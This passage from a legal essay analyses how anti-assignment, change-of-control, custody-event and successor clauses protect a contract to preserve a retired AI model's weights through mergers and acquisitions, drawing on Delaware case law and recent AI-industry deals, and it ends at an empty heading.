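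MTA argued that the clause did not mention mergers. LeGrow replied that the ordinary meaning of "by operation of law" covered them. MTA also pointed to a sentence at the end of clause 6.12, which let the parties' "successors and assigns" enforce the agreement. That sentence was subject only to "the preceding sentence", which dealt with assignments by CMP, so MTA concluded that the ban on assignment by Alberta did not apply to a successor by merger. LeGrow rejected this reading because it would make "by operation of law" meaningless. She took the enforcement sentence to refer to valid successors, and thought the use of "sentence" rather than "sentences" was probably a drafting error.

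MTA also complained that CMP would have a veto over every corporate deal Alberta made. LeGrow disagreed, because Alberta could have combined with MTA in a way that kept Alberta in existence, such as a reverse triangular merger. She declined to consider whether the merger had harmed CMP, since the *Star Cellular* test applies only to ambiguous clauses. She acknowledged the apparent unfairness, but held that sophisticated parties were "stuck with the results of their bargain", and dismissed the case.

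According to Weil's *Mergers and Restrictions on Assignments by "Operation of Law"*, the mine had apparently met the conditions for payment, so CMP avoided paying only because nobody was left who could claim the money. The contract for the sale of Alberta's shares had required Alberta to pass the $1 million to its former owners within five business days of receiving it. That arrangement would probably have worked if the new owner had kept Alberta in existence.

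### What the holder should take from it

The trust company in the running example is in a similar position to Alberta. It is owed a large sum on a distant date, and it may merge with another institution before then. The people arranging that merger might never look at a contract about one AI model. If the contract forbids both parties to assign by operation of law, the model could lose both the $2 million and the storage because of the merger, even if the merger did the developer no harm. A buyer that had acquired the developer by then would have a strong incentive to raise the defence.

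A forbidden merger by the developer has milder consequences for its creditors. Under Section 259, the developer's debts pass to the surviving company, which could hardly rely on its own breach to avoid paying. The trust company could still sue the survivor, and could also complain that the merger went ahead without its consent. In a contract for a model's benefit, the phrase therefore belongs only in the restriction on the developer, which owes the money. Clause 6.12 did the reverse and restricted only the party that was owed money.

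An exception for "any successor trustee" may not be enough, because a hostile buyer could argue that nobody ever appointed the bank that absorbed the trust company. A separate sentence would deal with that:

> Any entity that succeeds the holder by merger, consolidation or conversion, or otherwise by operation of law, becomes the holder without the developer's consent. Late notice does not end any of the holder's rights.

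Under Nardo's scheme, individuals hold the promises. Death can also transfer their rights by operation of law, so the sentence should name executors or substitutes too.

### *SQL Solutions* and the special case of licences

Not all courts share Delaware's view of reverse triangular mergers. In *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), a federal trial court in northern California held that such a merger did transfer the target's rights. The ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, calls this ruling "precedent" in California and Washington. That overstates its force, because a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

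The dispute concerned an intellectual property licence. As Tracey explains in *Prohibiting the Assignment of a License Contract* (2014), such a licence is treated as banning transfer even if it contains no ban. This lets the owner of a patent or copyright keep control over who may use it. Rights under ordinary contracts, by contrast, are presumed transferable unless the parties agree otherwise.

Courts have applied the stricter rule even to mergers within a single corporate group. In *Cincom v. Novelis* (2009), Cincom had licensed software to Alcan Ohio. Lorman's *Licenses Do Not Automatically Transfer in the Merger or Sale of a Business* (2009) quotes the licence as "non-exclusive and nontransferable". Alcan Ohio later became part of Novelis through a series of internal mergers, and Cincom sued for copyright infringement. Novelis argued that Ohio's merger statute did not use the word "transfer"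 and provided only that the surviving company "possesses" the old company's property. According to Faegre Drinker's *Will Your Intellectual Property Rights Survive Your Merger*, most state legislatures had removed "transferred" from their merger statutes to avoid this problem.

The federal appeals court still ruled for Cincom. It held that a patent or copyright licence is transferred whenever a company other than the named licensee comes to hold it (quoted in Shades of Gray Law's *Can't Transfer This*, 2009). Alcan Ohio was the only permitted licensee, and it no longer existed. This reasoning alone does not make a reverse triangular merger a transfer, because the named licensee survives. *SQL Solutions*, however, held that such a merger did transfer a copyright licence.

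Parsons declined to follow *SQL Solutions*, which he treated as a decision on California law. The court in that case had relied on California cases in which the result depended on whether a change in the legal form of a business's ownership affected the interests that the ban on assignment protects. Parsons objected that the court gave no further explanation for concluding that a change of ownership was an assignment. He was more concerned that this conclusion would upset Delaware's settled law on share sales.

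The 2013 ruling contradicted two federal trial court opinions, one on California law and one on New Jersey law, according to Law360's *Delaware Rethinks Reverse Triangular Mergers* (2013). But the court that decided *SQL Solutions* has not consistently ruled against buyers. In *Netbula, LLC v. BindView Development Corp.* (2007), Judge Jenkins rejected a copyright claim by Netbula, a small software firm, against BindView and Symantec. BindView had bought Netbula's original customer through a share purchase, and Symantec had then bought BindView through a reverse triangular merger. The defendants argued that the share purchase had assigned nothing, and that Netbula had no evidence of a ban on assignment. Nobody could find a copy of the licence, so the case is weak evidence of how the court would treat an express ban.

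The rule on licences could hurt a model's representative because it protects the owner of the intellectual property, and in the running example the developer owns whatever rights exist in the weights. Suppose the contract also licensed the trust company to run the model, and the trust company then merged into a bank. A buyer of the developer could cite *Cincom* and argue that the bank had no licence. Although it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, a holder that needs such a licence should make it expressly transferable to successors.

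### Control and legal form

Meso's best argument was that Roche had obtained everything an assignment would have given it. People restrict assignment because they care who is on the other side of a contract, and after a reverse triangular merger someone new makes the decisions. Roche had paid for the patents, controlled the company that owned them and shut down most of that company's work. If BioVeris had assigned the patents to Roche, Meso's practical position would have been much the same. A trust company could make the same argument about a developer whose new owner dismisses the staff who look after old weights.

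Delaware courts do not dispute that control has changed. Parsons relied on the doctrine of independent legal significance, under which a company that follows one part of the corporation statute need not meet another part's requirements just because both lead to the same result. He cited *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical* (2011), in which the court accepted a deal whose structure avoided a consent right that another structure would have triggered.

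The comparison with share sales is more persuasive than the doctrine. In a share sale, the developer's shareholders sell their own property, and the developer is not a party to the transfer. Delaware decisions from 1970 and 1999 hold that such a sale does not ordinarily assign the company's contracts. A reverse triangular merger also leaves the company with a new owner, so it would be odd to treat the two differently. If a change of control counted as an assignment, a court would also have to decide how many shares amount to control, and whether someone who gradually buys them on a stock exchange has caused an assignment. The parties can answer those questions better in advance.

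Delaware's approach is the better way to read a commercial contract, because a party that fears a new owner can ask for a clause about new owners. The trust company has lawyers and can do the same. The rule is much harder on someone who signed a standard clause believing it covered every kind of sale. Choosing California law might give such a holder an argument based on the interests the clause protects, but relying on *SQL Solutions* would be unwise when a sentence about control would protect the holder better. Morgan Lewis' *Delaware Chancery Court Holds That Reverse Triangular Merger Does Not Trigger Consent Requirement* treats control as a separate matter from assignment.

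The firm reads *Meso Scale* as confirming that buyers can use the structure to avoid non-assignment provisions, and as a warning to anyone drafting such provisions.

The Delaware rule also has limits that help a holder. The 1999 decision covers a share purchase "without more", and the 1970 decision makes an exception for fraud. A buyer that acquires the developer through a reverse triangular merger may later merge it into another company in the group, perhaps only to simplify the group's structure. The developer does not survive that second merger, so a ban on assignment by operation of law would apply. Much the same happened in *MTA Canada*, where the right to payment survived the sale of Alberta's shares but not the later merger.

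The table applies the Delaware cases to three versions of a restriction on the developer. The first forbids the developer to "assign this agreement or any right or duty under it" without the trust company's consent. The second adds "by operation of law or otherwise". The third keeps those words and adds that a change of control of the developer counts as an assignment.

| Form of deal | "Assign" only | With "by operation of law or otherwise" | With change of control added |
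|---|---|---|---|
| Asset sale that includes the contract | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Asset sale of the weights without the contract | Not caught | Not caught | Caught only if the definition of control covers asset sales |
| Forward merger, in which the developer disappears | Uncertain; the *Star Cellular* test probably applies | Caught, unless other terms make the clause ambiguous | Caught |
| Reverse triangular merger | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
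| Reverse triangular merger, then a merger of the developer into another group company | Uncertain, and only at the second merger | Caught at the second merger | Caught at the first merger |
| Sale of a controlling block of shares | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Conversion of a Delaware LLC into a corporation with the same owners | Probably not caught | Probably not caught | Probably not caught |

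## Writing a change-of-control trigger

A contract that attaches consequences to a change of control still has to define one. The phrase has no single legal meaning, and a buyer that wants to avoid the consequences will look for a deal just outside the definition. The drafter has to decide:

- whose control matters, the developer's alone or also that of the companies above it;
- what share of the votes amounts to control;
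- which transactions count;
- over what period to add together the steps of a deal done in stages;
- which events to exempt;
- what happens when the trigger applies.

Bond contracts commonly set the threshold for a change of control at more than 50 percent of the votes. That figure is easy to check, but someone with 35 percent may in practice run a company whose other shareholders each own little, and Britain's takeover code puts control at 30 percent. A low threshold is a problem for AI developers because they raise large sums from a few technology companies. After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, which would have met a 25 percent trigger even though Microsoft could not appoint the board.

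Votes can also be a misleading measure of control. For example, the trust that holds Anthropic's special class of stock will be able to elect most of the board without owning most of the company. A definition therefore needs a separate test for the power to appoint directors. It should exempt powers that already exist, or it might apply on the day such a trust's powers take effect.

A short definition for the running example might read:

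> A **change of control** occurs when any of the following happens, in one step or in related steps within 24 months, whether or not the developer takes part or could prevent it: (a) a person, or a group acting together, comes to hold more than 50 percent of the votes in the developer or a parent, or the power to appoint most of its directors; (b) the developer or a parent merges, and the people who held its votes beforehand hold 50 percent or less of the votes in the combined business; or (c) the developer sells or exclusively licenses most of its AI business. A "parent" is any entity that controls the developer, directly or through others. A public offering of shares is exempt unless it gives one person or group control under (a). Reorganisations that leave the same people in ultimate control are also exempt, as are powers to appoint directors that exist when the parties sign this contract.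 The developer must notify the holder as soon as a change of control is announced or, if nobody announces it, when it occurs. Within 30 days of the notice, the developer must show that it has a usable copy of the weights. The holder has 180 days from the notice to use any other right that this contract gives it on a change of control.

Paragraph (b) covers a merger of two widely held companies, after which no single person has a majority. The exemption for public offerings protects an ordinary listing, in which underwriters may briefly hold a large block of shares. The exemption does not cover a private company that becomes public by merging with a listed shell, because that merger can put new people in charge.

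Commercial contracts often let the other side terminate after a change of control. Termination would be a poor remedy for the trust company because it would free the developer from its storage duty. Early payment or a right to approve the deal would be more useful, and the holder could have either in addition to the check on the weights.

### The BodyArmor case

The words "whether or not the developer takes part" address a problem that caused the sports-drink maker BodyArmor to lose a dispute with its distributor in *American Bottling Company v. BA Sports Nutrition, LLC, et al* (2021). Judge LeGrow decided both that case and *MTA Canada*.

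In 2015 BodyArmor gave American Bottling the exclusive right to distribute its drinks throughout the United States. BodyArmor's chairman, Mike Repole, had worked with American Bottling's executives on an earlier brand and trusted them. Section 10.2 of the contract stated that BodyArmor had carefully investigated the distributor's reputation and personnel. Under the same section, the contract and the distributor's duties and privileges could not "be transferred by" any of several listed events without BodyArmor's approval, including a merger or a "change in the management or control" of American Bottling. Another section let BodyArmor terminate for cause, without paying a termination fee, if American Bottling transferred its rights "directly or indirectly" in violation of section 10.2.

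American Bottling belonged, through two layers of companies, to the publicly traded Dr Pepper Snapple Group. In July 2018 a merger that brought in the coffee company Keurig gave JAB Holding 87 percent of Dr Pepper Snapple, which became Keurig Dr Pepper. American Bottling and the two companies directly above it were not parties to the merger. But the new owners replaced American Bottling's chief executive and finance chief, who had also held two of its three board seats, and twelve of its officers left or lost their posts. In August BodyArmor terminated the contract for cause and, on the same day, signed a $300 million deal that gave Coca-Cola the distribution rights and a 15 percent stake.

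LeGrow held that BodyArmor had broken the contract. She applied Illinois law, which she described as generally similar to Delaware's on contract interpretation. She read "by" to mean "through the instrumentality of", so a change of control mattered only if it was the means by which American Bottling's rights moved to someone else. American Bottling had the same rights after the merger as before. She also held that the termination clause covered only transfers made by American Bottling, which had done nothing. In any case, she found that control of American Bottling had not changed, because the same companies still owned it and could appoint its directors, even though new people sat on its board.

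BodyArmor relied on the sentence about personnel. LeGrow answered that parties who care about particular people can write a "key man" clause, which names them and specifies what happens if they leave. On BodyArmor's reading, ordinary retirements would eventually have allowed it to terminate, and nobody could have known in advance which departure would be enough.

Her reading gives the words "change in the management or control" little effect, since a change of control hardly ever transfers a company's contracts by itself. Coca-Cola's in-house and outside lawyers had read the clause as BodyArmor did, although Coca-Cola still made BodyArmor promise to cover its liability if American Bottling sued. It is safer to make the change of control itself the trigger, without requiring a transfer. West (2022), in *Traps For the Conventional M&A Thinker*, gives a clause much like BodyArmor's as an example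 and warns that "directly or indirectly" does not necessarily cover a sale of shares in a company above the target.

The ruling left a jury to decide damages and whether Coca-Cola had wrongly interfered with the contract, at a trial set for 31 January 2022. The parties settled before the trial, as Beverage Digest's *Courts* reported on 25 January. Keurig Dr Pepper (2022) recorded a $299 million gain from the settlement in its first-quarter results. By comparison, BodyArmor would have had to pay between $182 million and $264 million if it had waited until January 2020 to terminate without cause.

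### Whose actions count

The same difficulty had already decided two cases under broader transfer restrictions. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Borealis Power Holdings Inc. v. Hunt Strategic Utility Investment, L.L.C.* (2020), the parties disputed a 1 percent stake near the top of a chain of companies that held part of Oncor, a Texas electricity business. Sempra owned about 80 percent of Oncor, and TTI owned the rest. Hunt owned 1 percent of TTI's ultimate holding company, and two other investors, Borealis and Cheyne Walk, owned 49.5 percent each.

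Hunt wanted to sell its stake in the holding company to Sempra. Borealis claimed a right to buy the stake first under the holding company's shareholder agreement. Sempra relied on a different contract, which gave it a right of first refusal if TTI intended to transfer its Oncor units. That contract defined "transfer" to include any "direct or indirect" transfer, and the trial court found that Hunt's sale qualified because the holding company existed only to own a share of Oncor.

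The Supreme Court reversed. The restriction bound only TTI and its permitted transferees, and Hunt was neither, so the court did not need to decide whether Hunt's sale was an indirect transfer. Hunt also could not "unilaterally cause" TTI to act (opinion quoted in Reed Smith 2020).

Under another sentence worth copying from Sempra's contract, it counted as a transfer if whoever controlled a corporate member stopped controlling it. This covers a new owner above the member even if the member sells nothing. But *Borealis* shows why such a definition may not be enough. If the main clause applies only when the developer "transfers" something, a buyer can argue that the developer did nothing, however wide the definition. The model definition instead applies when an event occurs, whoever causes it.

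In *Sixth Street v. Dyal* (2021), the investment firm Sixth Street had sold a minority stake in itself to a fund run by Dyal. Their agreement prohibited an investor from transferring "its Interests", and Venable (2025) reports that the definition of a transfer included indirect transfers. Skadden's *Which Affiliates Are Bound by Restrictive Covenants Hinges on the Language* (2021) reports that a company above the fund then agreed to sell the business that included the fund's general partner, which manages the fund. The sale would combine Dyal with Owl Rock, which Sixth Street regarded as a competitor.

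The Court of Chancery refused to stop the sale. The judge wrote that the fund "is transferring nothing in the Transaction", as quoted in Institutional Investor's *Delaware Court Decision Paves Way for Blue Owl Deal*. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed within a month, according to Sidley's *Indirect Transfers May Not Include Upstairs Entities*. The judge also found that Sixth Street had sued as part of a calculated effort to force a buyback of the stake, Axios' *Judge rules $12 billion Dyal-Owl Rock SPAC merger can proceed* (2021) reports. A developer's lawyers will worry about the same tactic. A holder that can delay a large acquisition over one model's files can demand far more than the files are worth, so the rights attached to the trigger should be proportionate to the promise.

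LeGrow discussed cases in which other courts found that a sale of a parent's shares triggered a right of first refusal, and she attributed those rulings to broader contract wording. Weil's *A Critical Determination* says that parties may agree to treat a change of control at a parent company as an assignment by its subsidiary. If the holder wants to forbid a sale of the parent's shares rather than attach consequences to it, the parent should also sign the contract, because the developer cannot control its own owners.

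### Replacing the board

Someone can take over a company without buying most of its shares, by persuading the other shareholders to elect new directors. Some bond contracts therefore treat the replacement of most of the board as a change of control, unless the existing directors approved the newcomers. Lawyers call this a continuing-director clause or, where it lets lenders demand repayment, a "proxy put". It might appeal to a trust company that counts on the present board to keep old model weights.

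Delaware judges have been wary of these clauses because they make it expensive for shareholders to vote against the incumbents. *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals* (2009) involved $575 million of notes whose holders could demand repayment if continuing directors lost their majority. Two investors were each trying to elect new directors. Vice Chancellor Lamb held that Amylin's board could "approve" the rival candidates under the notes while campaigning against them. It only had to conclude in good faith that electing them would not materially harm the company or its shareholders. He warned that a clause denying the board any power to approve rival candidates might be unenforceable because of its effect on shareholders' votes.

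In *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy* (2013), the hedge fund TPG-Axon wanted to replace the whole board of SandRidge, an oil and gas company. The directors told shareholders that this could oblige SandRidge to offer to buy back $4.3 billion of notes, and they would not approve the fund's candidates. Chancellor Strine held that directors may refuse approval only if the candidates pose a specific and substantial risk to the company or its creditors, for example because they lack integrity or plan to leave the company unable to pay its debts. He barred the directors from campaigning against the fund until they approved its candidates.

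After *SandRidge*, a continuing-director clause gives the trust company little protection against a competent and honest slate that thinks storing old models is a waste. The board would usually have to approve those candidates, and its approval would keep the trigger from applying. A stricter version, sometimes called a "dead hand" clause, removes the board's power to approve candidates who first stood in a contested election. In a 2014 case involving Healthways, the Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim that the lender had aided the directors' breach of duty by agreeing to a dead hand clause. A trust company that insisted on one might face the same claim.

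A $2 million payment would hardly deter shareholders of a large developer from voting as they liked, but a $4.3 billion payment might. Even small payments could together look like a defence for the incumbents if a developer signed hundreds of similar contracts. The clause can also miss a change that everyone agrees to. In November 2023, the deal that brought Sam Altman back as OpenAI's chief executive replaced most of its board, and the departing directors had accepted their successors. The model definition therefore leaves out elections of individual directors and covers only cases where someone new has gained the power to appoint most of the board.

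### OpenAI and Cursor

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. According to *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI had negotiated a contract with Cursor that let it cancel for a limited period following a "change of control". The contract is private, so this is OpenAI's account of it.

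OpenAI used the power for a different reason. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because it believed that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It did not claim that Cursor had breached this contract. A change-of-control right is valuable because its holder can act on a suspicion about the buyer without proving it in court.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, which it described as the maximum notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply future models in the meantime. The proposed date is exactly 90 days after the closing, which suggests a 90-day window, though OpenAI did not state the length. That would be short for a trust company that first had to discover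 the sale, inspect the weights and consult lawyers, so the model definition allows 180 days, counted from the developer's notice.

The same purchase also shows how much can happen before control changes. SpaceX first announced a $10 billion collaboration with an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to the investor Tunguz. By the time it announced the purchase in June, it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months, according to Fortune (2026). Under the model definition, neither the collaboration nor the unexercised option would have been a change of control. For disclosure purposes, American securities rules treat someone who can acquire shares within 60 days as already owning them, and a contract could use the same test. Requiring notice to the holder when anyone gets an option to buy the developer would give earlier warning.

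### Deals that leave the company behind

Since 2024, large technology companies have made several deals to hire an AI company's leaders and license its technology without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's founders, along with most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company with a new chief executive. Britain's competition authority later decided that the arrangement counted as a merger under its rules, and cleared it.

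In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology, reportedly for about $2.7 billion, and hired the company's two founders and part of its research team. In July 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from Windsurf, which makes coding software, and hired its chief executive and some of his colleagues. It took no stake in Windsurf. A few days later another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf.

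These licences did not necessarily remove anyone's weights, since a non-exclusive licence lets the owner keep and use its models. The danger is that a stored model will be neglected, because the people who made the promise and know how to run the old system have left, and much of the money may have gone to investors. The developer still owes the storage and the $2 million, but it may have few staff and little reason to meet those obligations.

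A second trigger could address this by looking at the weights and the people directly:

> A **custody event** occurs when (a) the developer agrees to or plans anything that would leave it without a usable copy of the weights under its own control; or (b) at least three of the five people named in the schedule leave the developer within one year. The developer must notify the holder of a custody event at once. Within 30 days, and before carrying out anything described in (a), the developer must show that it has a usable copy and name the people responsible for that copy. The developer must name a replacement for each person who leaves.

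The five people named should include the engineers who maintain the stored models as well as the company's leaders. The table shows how both definitions apply to the deals. In each deal, the company that lost its independence or its staff counts as the developer.

| Deal | Change of control | Custody event |
|---|---|---|
| Keurig merger above American Bottling | Yes, through the rule on parents | Yes, if three named people left within a year |
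| Microsoft and Inflection | No | Very likely, because most of the staff left |
| Google and Character.AI | No | Only if three named people were among those hired |
| Google and Windsurf | No | Only if three named people were among those hired |
| Cognition's purchase of Windsurf | Yes | Not from the purchase alone |
| SpaceX's collaboration with Cursor | No | No |
| SpaceX's purchase of Cursor | Yes | Not from the purchase alone |

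Extending paragraph (c) of the change-of-control definition to non-exclusive licences would cover the three licence-and-hire deals, but it could also cover ordinary business, such as a developer offering its models through a cloud company. Part (a) of the custody event should cause few false alarms, because a developer can change storage providers or lend a copy to a government tester without triggering it, as long as the developer keeps a usable copy. Part (a) also covers the sale of the weights without the contract, which an anti-assignment clause misses.

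Part (b) is more prone to false alarms. Suppose each of the five people has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, and the developer replaces leavers at the end of the year. If one departure were enough, part (b) would be triggered in about 67 percent of years, or roughly 34 times over the 50-year contract. Requiring three departures reduces this to about 6 percent, or roughly three times over the contract. Colleagues often leave together, so the true figure may be higher, although a joint departure is a better reason to check on the weights.

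The parties could reduce false alarms further by counting only people who join a company that has also licensed the developer's models. That would still cover a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, but it would miss a developer that dismisses its archive team to save money. The broader version is better if the trigger only requires a check on the files, which might take an engineer a day. If the trigger also made the $2 million payable, three false alarms would be much harder to accept, and the narrower version would be fairer to the developer.

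## Requiring the buyer to assume the commitment

With a change-of-control trigger, the trust company learns of the developer's new owner and can demand a check on the weights, but the new owner owes nothing. Bond lawyers use a standard term to bind the buyer, called a successor clause or successor obligor clause. The bond issuer promises not to merge into another company, or sell "all or substantially all" of its assets, unless the surviving company or the purchaser expressly takes on the debt.

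The promise appears in an indenture, a contract between the issuer and a trustee that acts for all the bondholders, much as the trust company acts for the model. The 1999 indenture of Liberty, a media group, is typical. It required the successor to sign a supplement taking on the payments and every other obligation, and to deliver it to the trustee. The deal could not leave the bonds in default and had to come with an officer's certificate and a lawyer's opinion.

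The clause also suits issuers, because they can sell the whole business without first repaying the bonds. Under Liberty's indenture, the successor's signature released Liberty. A developer that copied such a clause unchanged could end its own liability by finding any buyer willing to sign.

### A buyer that wanted the debt

The leading case, Judge Winter's opinion in *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank* (1982), concerns a buyer that was eager to assume the seller's commitments. In March 1979 the shareholders of UV Industries approved a plan to sell its businesses within a year and distribute the proceeds. The table shows each part's share of UV before the sales.

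| Part of UV | Revenue | Operating profit | Book value of assets | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Pacific Electric | 60% | 81% | 44% | A subsidiary of Reliance Electric |
| Oil and gas | 2% | 6% | 5% | Tenneco (most of it) |
| Mueller Brass and mining | 38% | 13% | 34% | Sharon Steel |
| Cash and other liquid assets | – | – | 17% | Sharon Steel |

Before UV made its first payment to shareholders, the indenture trustees got it to set aside $155 million for the bonds. In November Sharon bought everything UV had left and signed an agreement to assume its debts. The debts carried interest of 5⅜ to 9¼ percent when rates were high, so taking them over was cheaper for Sharon than new borrowing. UV then announced that it owed nothing more on the debts, but the trustees refused to countersign the agreement.

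Sharon argued that it had bought "all" of UV's assets because it had bought everything UV owned on that day. Winter found this reading self-defeating because if the money from the earlier sales counted as an asset, so did the money from Sharon, and UV had never parted with its assets. He looked instead to the clause's purpose of letting borrowers sell their businesses while assuring lenders of "a degree of continuity of assets". He held that when a company liquidates in pieces, the last buyer can take over the debt only if it receives all or substantially all of what the company owned when it adopted its liquidation plan. Sharon had received 51 percent by book value. Winter did not think the question was close, and he set no percentage. The bonds fell due at once, and UV also had to pay the premium that the indentures required for early repayment.

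On this reasoning, a buyer's agreement to assume a commitment gives little protection unless the buyer also receives the property needed to fulfill it. Bondholders rely on a business that earns money, while a promise to store a model's weights relies on having the weights. The duty to store them therefore has to pass to whoever receives them.

### Four distributions at Liberty

In *The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company v. Liberty Media Corporation* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Holland, applied New York law to a case in which nobody had offered to assume any debt. Liberty had about $4.2 billion of bonds outstanding and had been distributing businesses to its shareholders. As a share of its book value in March 2004, it had distributed 19 percent in 2004 (international cable), 10 percent in 2005 (mainly a stake in Discovery) and 23 percent in 2009 (mainly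 a stake in DirecTV). It then planned to distribute another 15 percent, including the Starz television business, for a total of 67 percent. A lawyer for an anonymous bondholder called this a "disaggregation strategy" and threatened to declare a default, but Liberty went to court first.

The bondholders' trustee had some good arguments. Liberty's chairman, John Malone, had called the 2004 distribution "the first shoe to drop", and Liberty's clause mentioned a "series of transactions". Liberty still won, because the trial judge found that each distribution had followed from a separate business decision and that Liberty had no master plan to strip the company. Holland applied Winter's distinction between a scheme to liquidate and sales decided on one at a time, and refused to treat the four transactions as one.

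The court therefore never decided whether 67 percent is "substantially all". In *B.S.F. v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1964), a company sold shares that made up about 75 percent of its assets, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was enough (McGimpsey and Hensley, *Successor Obligor Clauses*, 2001).

The words "series of transactions" did not help the bondholders. Holland read them as confirming Winter's rule, because drafters had first recommended considering such a series a few months after *Sharon Steel* and the parties to Liberty's indenture had never negotiated the phrase. He wrote that bondholders who wanted more protection needed to negotiate a separate term. He quoted a stricter model term that bars a company from transferring even a "substantial part" of its assets unless its board believes that the transfer, together with all earlier ones, would not materially harm the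 bondholders or the company's ability to pay.

Both courts treated successor clauses as standard wording that should mean the same thing in every indenture. A contract about one AI model is not a standard document, so a court would have more reason to ask what its parties intended. But if the drafter borrows the phrase "substantially all", the other side can cite these cases.

### Naming the weights

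A developer could sell the only copy of one retired model's weights without coming anywhere near "substantially all" of its assets. A model that customers can no longer use earns no revenue. Its book value may also be close to zero, because American accounting rules generally treat research spending as an immediate expense. A clause for the running example therefore has to name the weights and keep percentages for the payment, which depends on the developer's wealth. It could read:

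> **Successors.** The developer must not complete any of the following until it has delivered to the holder the undertaking in Schedule 2, signed by the recipient or the surviving company (the **successor**): (a) a transfer of the weights, or of exclusive rights in them, that would leave the developer without a usable copy that it may keep; (b) a merger that the developer does not survive; or (c) a transfer after which the developer has parted with assets that, at any one date in the previous ten years, produced more than half of its revenue or made up more than half of its book value. For (c), sales to customers do not count, and the transfers need not form part of a plan. The successor undertakes the storage under (a), the storage and the payment under (b), and the payment under (c). It owes these duties directly to the holder, jointly and severally with the developer, and must obtain the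 same undertaking from any later successor. "The weights" means the files whose checksums appear in Schedule 1, and any copy or converted version that can run the model.

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anything in the file changes. The trust company can use it to confirm that the buyer received the right files undamaged.

The sale of Federal Pacific Electric alone would have triggered paragraph (c), because that business produced 60 percent of UV's revenue. The paragraph would also have applied to Liberty in 2009, when the running total reached 52 percent. The exemption covers only sales to customers because a wider one, for deals in the ordinary course of business, would again allow the argument Liberty used to win. The trial judge had found that buying and selling companies was part of Liberty's regular business. The drawback is that a developer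 that gradually replaces its old business with a new one may also need signatures. Most buyers should accept that for a $2 million payment.

The buyer has to sign before closing, while it still wants something from the developer, because it has no reason to sign afterwards. An employee-protection clause on Law Insider, a website that collects contract terms, sets the same deadline. The company is in breach if it does not get its successor's express agreement to be bound before the takeover. The agreement must also be "satisfactory to the Employee". A trust company with the same right of approval could delay a large deal by disputing the wording, so the running example fixes the form in a schedule and does not require the holder's signature.

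The buyer must also make its promise directly to the trust company. In purchase agreements, buyers often promise to take on certain contracts, but they make that promise to the developer, and such agreements commonly deny any rights to outsiders. If the developer dissolves after the sale, there may be nobody left with a reason to enforce the promise.

Unlike a bond issuer, the developer remains liable after the sale, because "jointly and severally" means that the trust company can demand full performance from either the developer or the buyer. The developer's liability matters because a successor clause does not require the buyer to be financially sound. Sharon pointed out that UV could have sold everything to a company with little capital and heavy debts. Winter answered that shareholders would insist on cash from such a buyer, which makes the sale less likely. That gives some reassurance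 to bondholders but none to the trust company, because shareholders who have received cash have no reason to care what happens to an old model.

The same duty has to bind every later buyer, since weights can change hands several times in 50 years. If they are sold four times and each seller has a 90 percent chance of obtaining the undertaking, the chance that all four obtain it is only about 66 percent. Continuing liability should improve those odds, because a seller still responsible for the storage wants the next owner to share the burden.

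If the buyer never signs an agreement to assume the commitment, and no court holds it liable for the seller's debts, the trust company can only sue the developer for breaking the clause and ask a court to stop the sale.

### When the developer survives the deal

A reverse triangular merger does not trigger the successor clause, because the developer survives and transfers nothing. Broadening the clause to cover such mergers would hardly help, since the developer is already bound and signing again would add nothing. UV's guarantees, for example, restricted even mergers of other companies into UV, but they required a written assumption only if a company other than UV survived.

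The new parent needs to sign the commitment because it can strip the developer of its assets. Liberty's bondholders faced a similar problem, because after the last distribution their debtor would still exist and owe them the full debt but would no longer own businesses worth billions.

A parent guarantee is a promise by the parent to perform if its subsidiary does not. UV gave guarantees of this kind for the lease obligations of its subsidiary Mueller Brass. Two local governments had issued bonds to build plants for Mueller Brass, and its rent covered the bond payments. The guarantees had their own successor clause. They also allowed UV and Mueller Brass to merge with each other only if a lawyer confirmed that the lease and the guarantee would remain separate claims in a bankruptcy. The trust company should ask for a similar term, because if the parent later absorbs the developer, there will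 be one debtor instead of two.

The developer cannot sign for a future parent, but it can promise to obtain the parent's guarantee. In a reverse triangular merger, the developer is a party to the merger agreement, so it can refuse to sign until the parent has given the guarantee. If a buyer instead purchases shares directly from the shareholders, the developer may have nothing to sign. In that case, the contract can only attach a consequence to the missing guarantee, such as a duty to deposit the $2 million.

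Buyers often make acquisitions through a new holding company with no other assets, so the contract should require a guarantee from the buyer's ultimate parent company, or from a company with a stated minimum of net assets. Once the last copy of the weights is gone, a guarantor can only pay damages, so a better guarantee would require the parent to keep a usable copy itself.

The contract might also forbid dividends, share buybacks and transfers within the group that would leave the developer with less than $4 million in liquid assets above its other debts. Liberty's indenture had no such protection. Holland noted that it contained no term on dividends or buybacks, and none requiring a minimum credit rating or ratio of assets to debts.

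A $4 million floor places no burden on a large developer until someone tries to strip its assets. But the floor does not reserve the money for the trust company, so other creditors can claim it too. The new parent also appoints the directors who must maintain the floor. That weakens the stricter model term Holland quoted, which depends on the board's opinion. Fixed figures and a yearly certificate leave the board less room for a convenient opinion. If the directors ignore the floor anyway, the trust company may be suing a company with no assets left, so the floor works best with a guarantee.

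### Nvidia's assurance about Hugging Face

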